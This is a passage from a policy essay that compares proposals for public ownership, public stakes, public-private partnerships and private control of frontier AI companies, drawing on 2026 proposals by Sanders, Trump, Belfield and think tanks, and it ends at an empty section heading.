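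The proposal's main weakness is its pay rule, which could drive away the talented staff who are the chief reason Schneier and Sanders value the companies. Their point about cheap competitors also weakens the case for a rescue. If free models are only a few months behind, the government could run those on public computers and let the companies close. Splitting research from computing might also cause trouble, since researchers would have to get computing time for their experiments from separately owned utilities.

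Waiting for a company to fail has the advantage that its shares are then cheap. But the government would own a business that loses money, so the public would benefit only from the service and from control over it, not from profits.

### Confiscation without a bailout

The journalist Spencer Ackerman would pay the owners nothing. He made the case in a column for the news site Zeteo at the end of October 2026, reprinted on 2 November in his newsletter, Forever Wars, as *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). He argues that a few untrustworthy executives control a technology that could destroy white-collar jobs and that some of its own developers think might kill everyone. He therefore treats its ownership as a question of sovereignty. Many readers thought he was proposing a bailout, partly because France had paid industry heavily for its nationalisations in the 1980s, so Ackerman added an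 introduction to correct them.

He would use the Defense Production Act (DPA). An earlier Forever Wars essay, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* (November 2025), explains how. AI executives say that their industry is vital to national security. When they run out of money and ask for help, the government could accept this claim, declare AI a critical resource and make itself the priority customer, at prices "just pennies shy of confiscatory". It could also put the companies into receivership.

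Ackerman concedes that the Defense Production Act (DPA) may not permit outright nationalisation. The Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel industry in 1952, and a year later Congress let the DPA's power to requisition property lapse. He hopes that Congress will restore that power, or that the courts will allow nationalisation anyway. A Congress willing to restore it could instead pass an ordinary nationalisation law, with rules about who runs the companies afterwards. The DPA gives its powers to the president, so confiscation under it would move control from a few executives to one politician. Ackerman admits in the earlier essay that he has no full programme for what would follow.

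### A public option beside private firms

A government can also build AI of its own and leave private firms alone. Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, a study from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, compare public AI programmes around the world and find four approaches:

- In outsourced provision, the government obtains AI or computing power from firms. India's programme offers researchers and start-ups more than 18,000 processors from ten bidders, which keep ownership of the machines and charge discounted rates for an initial 36 months.
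- In networked collaboration, the government funds universities and non-profit institutes. New York State does this with Empire AI, a computing centre at the University at Buffalo whose technical decisions it leaves largely to scientists.
- In state-corporate fusion, the government works through state-owned enterprises and investment funds, as in China and the United Arab Emirates.
- With a public option, the government pays for an AI resource and runs it, while private firms go on selling theirs.

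Japan already has a public option for AI computing, the AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure, which the state runs and opens to companies as well as public researchers. Sitaraman and Parek acknowledge that it is small compared with private systems. Governments can also provide models. The Emirati government owns Falcon, a language model for Arabic speakers, whom commercial developers may serve poorly.

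A public option is not nationalisation, because no private firm loses property. In most cases it is not a public-private partnership (PPP) either, because the state bears the cost and the risk and does the work, and the company that supplies the chips is an ordinary contractor. It would become a PPP if, for example, a firm invested in the computing centre and ran it for 20 years in return for a share of the fees. The Indian scheme is closer to procurement, and Empire AI is closer to a research grant.

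A public option avoids the hardest problem with takeovers because it does not have to beat the leading laboratories. A public model a year behind the frontier could still serve schools and hospitals and limit what firms can charge them. However, the government would need steady funding and skilled staff for many years. Citizens would gain a cheaper service and some control over it through their elected representatives. They would have no claim on the private laboratories' profits and no say over what those laboratories build next.

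### Public shares in private firms

Other proposals would leave the companies in business and give the public part of their shares. On 5 June 2026, President Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Four weeks later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake. Senator Sanders had meanwhile introduced his bill, which would take half of every large AI company.

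| Proposal | Share | Votes | Use of the money | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's remarks | Not specified | Not specified | Undecided | No stake in a frontier laboratory publicly agreed |
| OpenAI's offer | 5 per cent, with similar stakes from other laboratories | No terms published | A fund or accounts for citizens | Very preliminary in July; no agreement announced since |
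| Senator Sanders's bill | 50 per cent of each class of share | All votes on those shares, cast by a public commission | Payments to the public, and services such as health care and housing | Not passed; lapses in January 2027 |

Trump has in mind voluntary stakes similar to the one the government already holds in the chipmaker Intel, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). His cabinet had not agreed on what to do with the shares. Munis (2026), in *'Make AI work for ordinary people'*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the equity towards Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children. Trump was still only considering the stakes as of 1 November, according to Kyrylenko (2026) in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout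 Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*.

The 5 per cent stake OpenAI reportedly offered would be worth about $43 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* describes the talks as "conceptual" and reports that the plan might need an act of Congress. Although large for a gift, the sum is only about $125 for each of the country's roughly 340 million people. A fund that held the stake and paid out 5 per cent of its value annually would give each person around $6 a year.

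The Sanders bill would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Each company would have to issue enough new shares for the Treasury to hold half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury and receive nothing for them, so every existing investor's stake would halve. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from their AI business.

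*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that paying out 5 per cent of the fund each year, or $350 billion, would provide more than $1,000 per person. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) notes that the fund could not sell its shares. Because private investors would keep half the shares and also receive dividends, the companies would have to distribute $700 billion a year to send the fund $350 billion. Several of the best known, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were not yet profitable in June 2026.

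His office also says that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses and the government would not. The government would have paid nothing for its stake, so it would have no purchase price to lose. But as half-owner, it would bear half of any fall in value, and the public would get smaller payments.

The voting rights may matter more than the money. A commission of seven, appointed by the president from lists drawn up by congressional leaders and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and choose as many directors as the shares allowed. No more than four members could belong to one party, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The directors could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit without breaching their legal duties. Because the fund would receive half of each class of share, founders could not outvote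 it with shares that carry extra votes. Half is one vote short of a majority, but the commission would usually prevail, so in practice the bill comes closer to nationalisation than to a minority stake.

The bill had no cosponsors when the senator introduced it, and Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the senator that the public should own equity in AI companies but that he could not support a 50 per cent stake.

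### When the regulator is also a shareholder

A government that owns part of a company loses money when it restrains that company. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) makes this point about decisions to limit a model's release. Washington had delayed GPT-5.6 only days before the news of OpenAI's offer. DeHaven adds that the government also buys from AI firms, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them, and he does not believe it can stay neutral in those roles while owning shares.

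The conflict is real, but a small stake adds little to it because the federal government already takes 21 per cent of corporate profits in tax. If a safety rule reduced a profitable laboratory's profits by $10 billion, the Treasury would lose $2.1 billion in tax whether or not it owned shares. A 5 per cent stake would add about $0.4 billion to that loss, and a 50 per cent stake about $4 billion.

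Taxing firms and owning shares in them create different temptations for a government. If a rule moves customers from one firm to another, the government can tax the second firm's profits instead, but a shareholder in the first firm loses out. So a government with shares in today's leading laboratories has a reason to protect them from newcomers, even if it owns the same percentage of each. It also has a reason to rescue them, as NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* points out. Yearly payments to every household would make the government more tempted to do both, because voters would notice when a strict regulator made their payment smaller.

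Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, accepts small public stakes but wants strict limits on them. He suspects that companies might offer 1, 2 or 5 per cent as political insurance, to avoid harsher regulation or a break-up. His main safeguards are these:

- A separate public fund holds the shares, and no ministry that regulates, buys or uses AI has charge of them.
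- The law caps or suspends the fund's votes. The fund takes no board seats, or gives them to independent trustees with a narrow financial mandate.
- The company gets no exemption from competition, liability or safety law, no preference in government contracts and no automatic rescue.

These rules would make it harder for an official to treat a company leniently in order to raise its share price. They would do less to restrain the legislature, which writes the safety laws and would also benefit from spending the fund's income. Kalash would reduce that risk by giving the public some of its return in other forms, such as computing time for universities and start-ups.

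A non-voting stake can give the public a share of the gains, but it does not meet the democratic aim. Its owners cannot stop a laboratory from building something they consider dangerous, which is the power Senator Sanders most wants the public to have. Kalash would leave such decisions to general laws, independent regulators and courts. That division is reasonable, and it guards against a government using its votes to control what models may output. But a legislature can pass those laws without owning shares, so the democratic part of Kalash's plan does not depend on the stake.

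If the aim is only to raise money, the main alternative to public ownership is tax. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested taxing the relevant companies or raising capital gains tax if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. With taxes, the government would avoid a shareholder's conflict of interest, but a tax on profits would raise little from companies that are not yet profitable. A public fund that was free to sell its shares in those companies could raise money sooner, if investors still wanted to buy them.

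## The case for partnership between governments and AI firms

Governments can take part in building frontier AI without owning the firms that build it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) sets out the most detailed plan for doing so, a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership". Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, wrote the paper in September 2024 and posted it in July 2025. The paper also proposes domestic regulation, an international inspection agency and a treaty restricting sales of advanced chips, but only the partnership would train models itself.

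### Who would join Belfield's project

The members would be the US government, allied democracies and the companies that make advanced chips, run large data centres or train frontier models. Governments, firms and large investors would all put in money. Most members also have something else to offer:

- The US government would broker the deal, find land and electricity, speed up permits and guard the site.
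- US firms such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI would bring chip designs, experience with huge data centres and the skill of training models.
- Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan host the companies that make the chips or the machines for making them.
- Britain and Canada have researchers, and they already share intelligence with the United States.
- Canada, France and Scandinavia have plenty of electricity.

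Belfield's closest model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies helped to pay for a US-led design. His plan has five phases:

1. The members agree on the funding, location and private partners for a pilot. They promise to buy the next generation of chips in advance, because other customers will already have ordered the current one.
2. They build a computing cluster and train a frontier model on it, with risk assessments throughout. Members then use the model through a central service or through licensed organisations that receive a copy.
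3. If the pilot succeeds, they pay for a larger cluster and a larger model. They face the same decision again every one to two years.
4. The remaining private and national projects join. Nobody bans outside training runs, but chipmakers sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps to nobody else. Older chips go to other buyers later.
5. The partnership becomes a place to verify agreements with adversaries such as China, which remain outside it.

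### Why Belfield prefers willing firms

Belfield thinks the US government would get more from willing firms than from conscripted ones. Buying the firms at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, and taking them for less would provoke long lawsuits. The government has also had little practice running large industries in recent decades. He also doubts that the Defense Production Act's priority for government orders would help much.

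A partnership that lets firms profit from frontier AI avoids two problems with a government takeover. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, so a takeover that ended the profits would hurt the people whose cooperation the government needed. It could also cause a stock market crash, because technology companies account for about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Belfield doubts that any government would risk this.

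However, his plan relies on firms' consent only until the partnership controls the supply of chips. In the fourth phase, a firm has to choose between joining and waiting for second-hand processors. It would keep its shareholders and legal independence, but its decision to join would hardly be voluntary. That phase looks more like soft nationalisation than the partnership of willing firms he argues for.

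### How Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven properties. The allied project comes first on five: legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race with rivals, keeping the peace and resistance to misuse. It comes second on security and last on feasibility.

A national project ranks first on security, because a single government can impose the strictest vetting and guarding. It ranks second on legitimacy, safety and feasibility, and last on avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse. Private projects rank first on feasibility, since several already exist. They rank second on avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse, and last on legitimacy, security and safety.

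These ranks are Belfield's judgement, and he does not claim to settle the debate. Adding them up does not make sense, because an allied project that never starts is neither safe nor legitimate, so its last place on feasibility could outweigh all five of its first places.

The rankings for legitimacy and misuse depend on having several governments in charge. Yet Belfield expects the US government to make the main decisions, because voting could cause gridlock or leave Washington outvoted. Allies could object and, in the end, leave. The threat to leave is serious while the project needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips, but the East Asian members rely on the United States for defence and might not dare to go.

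His argument about peace is stronger because it does not require allies to have a vote. If several governments and companies have to know about a training run, the run is hard to keep secret, so a rival has less reason to fear a surprise attack.

### Is cost still a good reason to share?

Belfield's first argument for including allies and firms is that they can share the cost. He assumed that the largest training runs would grow ten-thousandfold from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, to about 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030. A run of that size would need tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 and as much electricity as a city of a million people. The investment would come to hundreds of billions of dollars, which hardly any company could afford.

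Most models so far have needed far less than 2 × 10^29 operations. Belfield tentatively expected a frontier run in 2025 to use 10^26 to 10^27. By Kaplan's figures, most of this year's Claude models fell below that range, and backslashN notes that the figures include the later stages of training. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations would be more than 2,000 times the size of most of them. Belfield warned that significant algorithmic improvements would make his proposals much less compelling.

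Total spending has still risen sharply. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, projected from past trends that the most expensive training run of 2026 would cost about $1.1 billion. Anthropic is spending about 35 times that amount a year, presumably on experiments, unreleased models and serving its customers as well as on training.

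Investors and customers have been willing to pay for frontier AI development. The research group Epoch AI expected revenue and new funding to let Anthropic and OpenAI expand their computing capacity faster than the world total in 2026. It also expected the industry's capital spending to approach $1 trillion. The US government therefore does not need to share the cost for frontier models to be built in the United States. That could change if investors lost confidence, but the government would then be rescuing the firms rather than helping them grow.

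A shortage of chips would be a better reason to bring in allies than a shortage of money, because the allies have the chip factories. Epoch AI thinks the top laboratories could be using a much larger share of the world's AI computing power within a few years, after which their computing power could grow only about as fast as total chip production.

Belfield's fourth phase requires drawing firms in by controlling chips, and smaller training runs also make this harder. If a firm can train a competitive model on a modest cluster of older processors, withholding the newest ones will slow its experiments but may not force it to join.

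### Security that firms would not buy alone

A narrower case for partnership concerns the theft of AI models. RAND grades their protection from SL1 to SL5, where SL5 could plausibly stop theft by the best-equipped states. In 2024, according to Belfield, no company had reached SL3.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that laboratories could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two or three years with private money, but that SL5 would take at least five years and need active support from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion.

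The draft SL5 standard would require a laboratory's research network to have no connection to the outside world. The model weights would be kept in enclaves, each within a single building, with outgoing connections too slow for a thief to copy the weights even after defeating every other defence. Large transfers between enclaves would be made on encrypted drives. A model that answers the public over the internet cannot run on such a network, so these measures mainly suit models that a laboratory uses for its own research.

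A firm that did all this would pay the whole cost, while much of the benefit would go to the rest of the country. It would also work more slowly than competitors that did not do the same. Belfield writes that staff in government facilities work in windowless rooms without personal devices and have to answer questions about their debts, drug use and sex lives. He expects such conditions to damage recruitment and slow research.

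Private firms also lack the power to take some security measures. They have no counterintelligence service, and Belfield notes that a US employer cannot reject applicants for being foreign citizens unless the government requires it to. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5.

Gekker and colleagues suggest five forms of public help:

- Secure sites: the government and firms build data centres to military specifications, perhaps starting from the Department of Energy's laboratories.
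- Expertise: government agencies test a laboratory's defences with methods that private testers do not have.
- Research: public money pays for long-term work on subjects such as cryptography and secure engineering.
- Rules: common standards bind every competitor, so a careful firm is not at a disadvantage.
- Finance: the government offers subsidies, tax breaks or contracts to firms that reach a verified level of security.

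They also propose vetting staff along the lines of government security clearances. They call all five forms partnerships, but only the secure sites are likely to involve a long-term contract with shared funding and risk. The others are mostly regulation, grants or advice. Secure sites also suit a long contract better than AI research does, because walls, power supplies and guard rotas go out of date more slowly.

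The agenda draws on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked security partnerships sixth in importance among possible priorities. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to laboratories and governments and could profit if they followed the advice. RAND asked independent reviewers to check the agenda for bias.

The timing is more worrying. Five years from July 2026 is mid-2031, whereas the task force behind the SL5 standard wants to make that level of security possible by 2028 or 2029. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so on the slower estimate full protection would arrive about three years after the models that most need it. This is a good reason to start on the buildings now, but not a reason for the government to own the laboratories or direct their research.

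### Partnerships without the United States or China

Most countries have no leading AI laboratory to form a partnership with. Under two proposals, these countries would build one together. One is the blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in November 2025. It is meant for "bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some computing power, but not enough to keep up alone. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of about 79,000 H100 chips, compared with 231,000 in China and more than a million in the United States.

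A companion article, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, compares training a model to writing a book, and running the model to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so countries can share that expense and then each run their own copy.

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Public AI Company" modelled on Airbus, the European aircraft maker. Its members would share pre-training, the expensive first stage of training, and sell their models through a single service. Each member would adapt the models to its own language and laws.

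| | Abecassis and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part? | Governments, which contribute money, computing power, data or staff | At least one body per country: a public laboratory, a private firm or a mixture |
| Who would own the models? | Members share the rights, either all together or in proportion to what they contribute | Each national body owns the version it adapts; ownership of the shared base model depends on a legal structure not yet chosen |
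| Who would decide on release? | The founding members, who could license the models, run them centrally or publish them | Each national body deploys its own version; there is no rule yet for the base model |
| What comes first? | A few core facilities and pooled computing | Ten people, two laboratories, three months and about $150,000 of computing |

The proposals disagree about models that anyone can download. Tan and colleagues would begin by building demand for them, since a new model costing $2 billion is a poor first product. Abecassis and colleagues do not think a country can depend on them, because some licences forbid military use and the United States or China may stop the release of the strongest ones. A company could reasonably start with downloadable models and replace them later.

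Finding customers may be harder than training a model. Tan and colleagues report that ChatGPT had about 80 per cent of the world's consumer chatbot market in July 2025, while the French company Mistral had less than 4 per cent even in France. Abecassis and colleagues worry less about this, because their members mainly want guaranteed access and a system they can trust with government work.

This year's smaller training runs make both proposals more feasible. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 processors and could carry out 10^26 operations in about four months if each processor sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second. However, the members would still need the methods that firms keep secret, and both proposals would still depend on American chips. The European Union has committed a little over €20 billion to AI computing, less than Anthropic now spends in a year.

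Abecassis and colleagues are more optimistic about talent. By their count, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This would include a researcher who was born in Toronto but has always worked in California, so the 87 are potential recruits rather than an existing workforce.

Members of either project could disagree about whether to release a model. If one government wants to publish it and another fears misuse, they cannot both have their way, because nobody can recall published weights. Abecassis and colleagues leave the decision to the founding members, which makes it easier to recruit governments but postpones the argument. The looser arrangement in *Airbus for AI* has a gap, because a national body that published its adapted version would in effect publish the shared base model too.

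### Public risk and private control

A partnership can leave the public bearing the risk while the firms keep control. In Belfield's pilot, governments promise to buy chips years ahead. If the project fails, they own a building full of ageing chips, while the firms still have their staff and methods. If it succeeds, the firms share the profits, and their engineers understand the model much better than the officials supposed to supervise it. Public support can also benefit a foreign buyer. Tan and colleagues give the example of Silo, a Finnish company that had help from publicly funded supercomputers before the US chipmaker AMD agreed to buy it for $665 million in 2024.

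Belfield replies that governments would commit money in stages and could stop after any of them, and that firms would also risk their own money. He concedes that merging perhaps four frontier projects into one would concentrate power, and he wants Congress and the courts to oversee the merged project. But he points out that only a handful of giant companies and their partners can afford to compete at the frontier anyway.

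Tan and colleagues would set milestones and plan how to shut the company down if it missed them. They also suggest that countries license their national bodies as public utilities. A licensed body might get cheap electricity and access to public data. In return, it would offer everyone an affordable service, publish its costs, submit to audits and let a regulator limit its profits to a fair return on its equipment.

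Utility regulation limits what a firm can gain from public support, but it normally also protects the firm from losses. Suppose a national body buys a cluster for $5.7 billion, the figure Abecassis and colleagues project for the leading cluster of 2026. Tan and colleagues suggest recovering the cost of equipment over two or three years because it becomes outdated so quickly. To recover the cost over three years with an 8 per cent return, the body would need about $2.4 billion in the first year, before paying for electricity or staff. A water company can collect such sums because its customers have no other supplier, but AI customers can switch to an American service or a free model. The government would then have to cover the shortfall or close the project, and ministers who had publicly launched a national AI company would be reluctant to close it.

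Proponents of partnership have a better answer on control. Gekker and colleagues want independent audits, possibly under a joint board of government and industry, and clear rules about who decides what. A contract could also require the government's consent before any model leaves the site. A government with those rights would have real authority over a laboratory it did not own, as long as it employed people who could understand the auditors' findings.

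## The case for keeping AI development in private hands

Some opponents of a state takeover also object to the government owning even a small share of an AI company. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that takeovers, shareholdings and profit-sharing deals all start from the same mistaken belief that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published the paper three days after President Trump's remarks about public stakes. Two days later, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) took much the same position for the Cato Institute in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objects to both nationalisation and public stakes, as Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity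 tax’*.

The case for keeping AI development in private hands combines four claims: competition drives progress, state ownership encourages favouritism, control of AI gives a government power over speech, and a government with shares in a company will protect it from competitors. All four are plausible, but several of the historical examples used to support them concern heavily regulated private companies, which makes them weak evidence about ownership.

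### Competition, the internet and the telephone

Thierer describes markets as a process of discovery. Nobody knows in advance which designs will work, so many firms have to try and most have to fail. Under state ownership, officials would decide which firms and methods deserve support. He points out that a few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms.

His main success story is the internet, but the internet began as a government project. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell* describes the first attempt to connect two universities over ARPANET, the US Defense Department's research network, in 1969. It also credits the rules that required telephone companies to open their lines to everyone. Private firms then built most of the commercial internet of the 1990s under light regulation. The example therefore supports leaving firms free to develop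 products, but not the idea that the state contributed nothing.

Thierer's example of failure is the regulated communications monopolies of the last century, under which he says markets stagnated and consumers lost new options. The US telephone monopoly, AT&T, belonged to private shareholders, and its laboratory, Bell Labs, was one of the best in the world. The American Enterprise Institute's *On AI’s 70th Birthday, a Warning About Excessive Regulation* acknowledges that Bell Labs went on producing groundbreaking research after a 1956 antitrust settlement confined AT&T to its regulated business, and that nobody can know whether the settlement slowed AI.

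The year when the US government ran the telephones would be better evidence for Thierer's case. Janson and Yoo (2013), in *The Wires Go to War*, describe how the government took control of the system on 31 July 1918 as a wartime measure. The Postmaster General, Albert Burleson, thought competition between telephone companies was wasteful. He told them to go ahead with mergers and approved 34 consolidations of competing systems, which helped AT&T regain its monopoly. He also guaranteed AT&T roughly its previous return while the government carried the risk. Call charges rose, the states objected, and the government gave the system back after a year.

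Even this was closer to a change of control than a change of owner, because the shareholders kept their shares and the old managers kept their jobs. Some of the mergers would probably have happened anyway, since many of AT&T's smaller competitors already wanted to sell and customers disliked paying for two telephones. A year is also too short to judge the effect on invention. Janson and Yoo conclude that state operation works best when the technology is stable and needs little new investment, and frontier AI meets neither condition.

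James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, cites a case with much more state control. He argues that the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US nuclear programme after the Second World War, put weapons ahead of electricity. This is good evidence that a state owner will pursue the state's own aims, but not much evidence of incompetence, since the government wanted weapons most.

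Competition may also need rules to survive. In AEI's *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30*, one contributor argues that detailed rules on sharing telephone infrastructure led to years of litigation, and that the industry was most dynamic where regulation receded. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) instead concludes from the same law that established companies can shut out competitors if they control facilities everyone needs, which in AI might be chips and data centres. If Brookings is right, keeping the state out would not be enough to produce the competition that Thierer wants.

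### Favouritism and capture

Thierer relies on the economist Alfred Kahn for his argument about favouritism. In the 1970s, President Carter put Kahn in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares. Kahn had argued that a commission responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to equate the public interest with the interests of the companies already in it. He concluded that the board was beyond reform and helped to abolish it.

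The airlines were private, so the board's history shows that a regulator can be captured without owning the companies it regulates. Kahn's reasoning also applies to a government shareholder, which would have the same responsibility and also a financial stake. But it is an equally strong argument against a powerful AI regulator.

Other cases involve government ownership. The US government holds a golden share in U.S. Steel, and the Trump administration used it to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) cites the 2008–2009 car industry rescue, when the Treasury became the controlling shareholder of General Motors and took a stake in Chrysler. Both companies then faced political lobbying over which dealerships and factories to close. An AI company might face similar pressure over a data centre in an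 important congressional district.

R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* adds the example of Airbus, whose A380 airliner fell more than two years behind schedule in 2006. When the company had to cut jobs, the French president and the German chancellor negotiated over which country's workers would lose theirs. The essay concedes that Airbus is a mixed case, but the example may support state ownership more strongly than that suggests. European governments backed Airbus because private investors had not produced a competitor to Boeing, and the company became one. Political interference harmed Airbus, but the company might not have existed without government backing.

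### Power over speech

People increasingly use AI to find information and form opinions, so a government that controlled the models could influence what people read and believe. Sacks warns of a "Central Government AI" with more power over information than any regulator has had. Huddleston and DeHaven argue that people who design AI systems have a right to free expression in doing so. They also worry that a government shareholder could obtain user data it could not otherwise get.

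Thierer gives the example of Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and jokes about the president. The broadcasters are private companies, and Carr's power over them comes from licensing. The case supports the fear of political pressure on speech, but it also shows that private ownership offers little protection when officials can withhold a permit. Owning shares would give the government a quieter means of pressure, because a large shareholder can telephone the chief executive, whereas a threat to a licence is usually public and a court can review it.

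### Protecting today's leaders

Huddleston and DeHaven warn that a government shareholder could protect the wrong firms. They cite headlines that declared Yahoo the winner in internet search in 1998 and MySpace a monopoly in 2007, and ask what would have happened if the government had invested in either company. It invested in neither, so the examples show only that winners are hard to predict. A fund that owned part of every large AI company would not need to predict them, but the government would still be tempted to keep newcomers out.

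The R Street Institute's golden share essay uses the example of Deutsche Telekom, in which the German state has kept a large stake since privatisation began in 1996. According to the essay, the company lobbied for rules that protected its old copper network, and Germany fell behind Scandinavia in broadband. But a fully private company with a copper network would have had the same reason to lobby. The comparison with Scandinavia also fits the argument poorly, because Sweden did not sell its first shares in its state telephone company, Telia, until June 2000. *From State to Market*, a survey of research on privatisation, lists the sale (Megginson and Netter, 2001).

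### What studies of ownership have found

Both sides can pick convenient examples, so larger studies are a better guide. Megginson and Netter review two main kinds, those that compare state-owned firms with similar private firms and those that compare firms before and after privatisation.

Most of the evidence favours private ownership. Three studies compared the performance of more than 200 firms in total in the three years before and after privatisation. On average, sales per employee rose by about 19 per cent after inflation, and profits rose from 8.6 to 12.6 per cent of sales. Total employment barely changed. A study of 23 international airlines found that moving from full state ownership to full private ownership would raise productivity growth by 1.6 to 2 percentage points a year in the long run. After ten years, an airline would be 17 to 22 per cent more productive than without the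 change.

These results come with several problems:

- Governments tend to sell their healthiest companies first, so some of the improvement may have happened without a sale.
- They often open markets to competition at the same time. A study of telephone reform in 30 African and Latin American countries found that competition was the most useful single reform, and that privatisation helped only alongside effective, independent regulation.
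- Profit is an unfair test of a company that the state owns for other reasons, such as security.

One study offers closer evidence of what a passive public stake in an AI company might do. During the Second World War, the US government seized German and Japanese shareholdings in 17 American companies and held between 35 and 100 per cent of their shares for up to 23 years. The companies performed no differently from private ones. However, the researchers found suitable private firms for comparison for only five of the 17. The companies also faced competition, and the government wanted to sell them at a good price. This suggests that a state shareholder does less damage when it has no other plans for the company, but that is not how Senator Sanders or President Trump describes a public stake.

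The survey barely covers research. It mostly measures profits, output, investment and jobs, and many of the companies are airlines, telephone companies and other utilities. Its closest evidence on discovery is a study of 92 Arctic expeditions between 1818 and 1909, of which governments funded 35 and private backers 57. The private expeditions made most of the major discoveries, while the public ones accounted for most of the ships and lives lost. The difference held after allowing for the expedition's goals and the leader's experience. The result is striking, but a government might still run a laboratory well even if it runs expeditions badly.

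The studies also mostly examine companies that left state ownership. Nationalising a frontier laboratory would move a company the other way, probably with staff who had not chosen to work for the state, and the effects might not be the same size in reverse.

More recent work is less favourable to private ownership. In *Privatization*, Radic, Ravasi and Munir (2021) review research from several fields. They describe the results of privatisation as mixed and think these results challenge the assumption that private owners necessarily make better use of resources. So the evidence supports a general presumption that commercial firms do better in private hands, especially where they have competitors. It does not show how much worse a state-owned AI laboratory would perform, or whether a 5 per cent public stake would do any harm.

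### Three versions of private ownership

People who oppose state ownership can support very different amounts of regulation. Three versions of their position need to be separated, because an argument for one can be an argument against another.

| Version | What the government does | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| No special rules | Leaves AI to the market and to laws already in force | Erwin comes closest, though he accepts a light-touch framework |
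| General law | Applies the same rules on liability, competition and safety to every firm | Thierer; Huddleston and DeHaven in a lighter form |
| Licensing | Requires permission to build or release models with dangerous capabilities | None of these writers |

Thierer accepts "generally applicable regulations" and broad taxes as alternatives to state ownership. Huddleston and DeHaven would start with what existing law covers, such as fraud and civil rights abuses, and would prevent states from writing different rules. They propose voluntary frameworks for safety and security, and they want limits on the government's own use of AI.

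General law cannot fully deal with very large harms, because a court can make a company pay for damage only up to what the company is worth. Licensing is meant to prevent such harms while keeping companies in private ownership. In 2023, Sam Altman proposed to the Senate that the most capable models be licensed. Congress made a similar choice for nuclear power in 1954, when it allowed private companies to own reactors under federal licence.

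Thierer counts licensing among the harms that nationalisation would bring. In his own examples, the airline board and the broadcasting regulator both abused or misdirected their power to grant permission. A narrow licence would reduce that danger. For instance, it could cover only a few named capabilities, and the regulator could be required to grant it to any model that passed published tests. It would still favour companies that could afford the tests.

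One can also oppose state shareholdings without sharing Thierer's confidence in markets. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), Mike Masnick describes the proposed stakes as a president demanding a cut from companies he could otherwise attack. He is open to a more careful debate about sharing any wealth AI produces.

### AI firms already depend on the state

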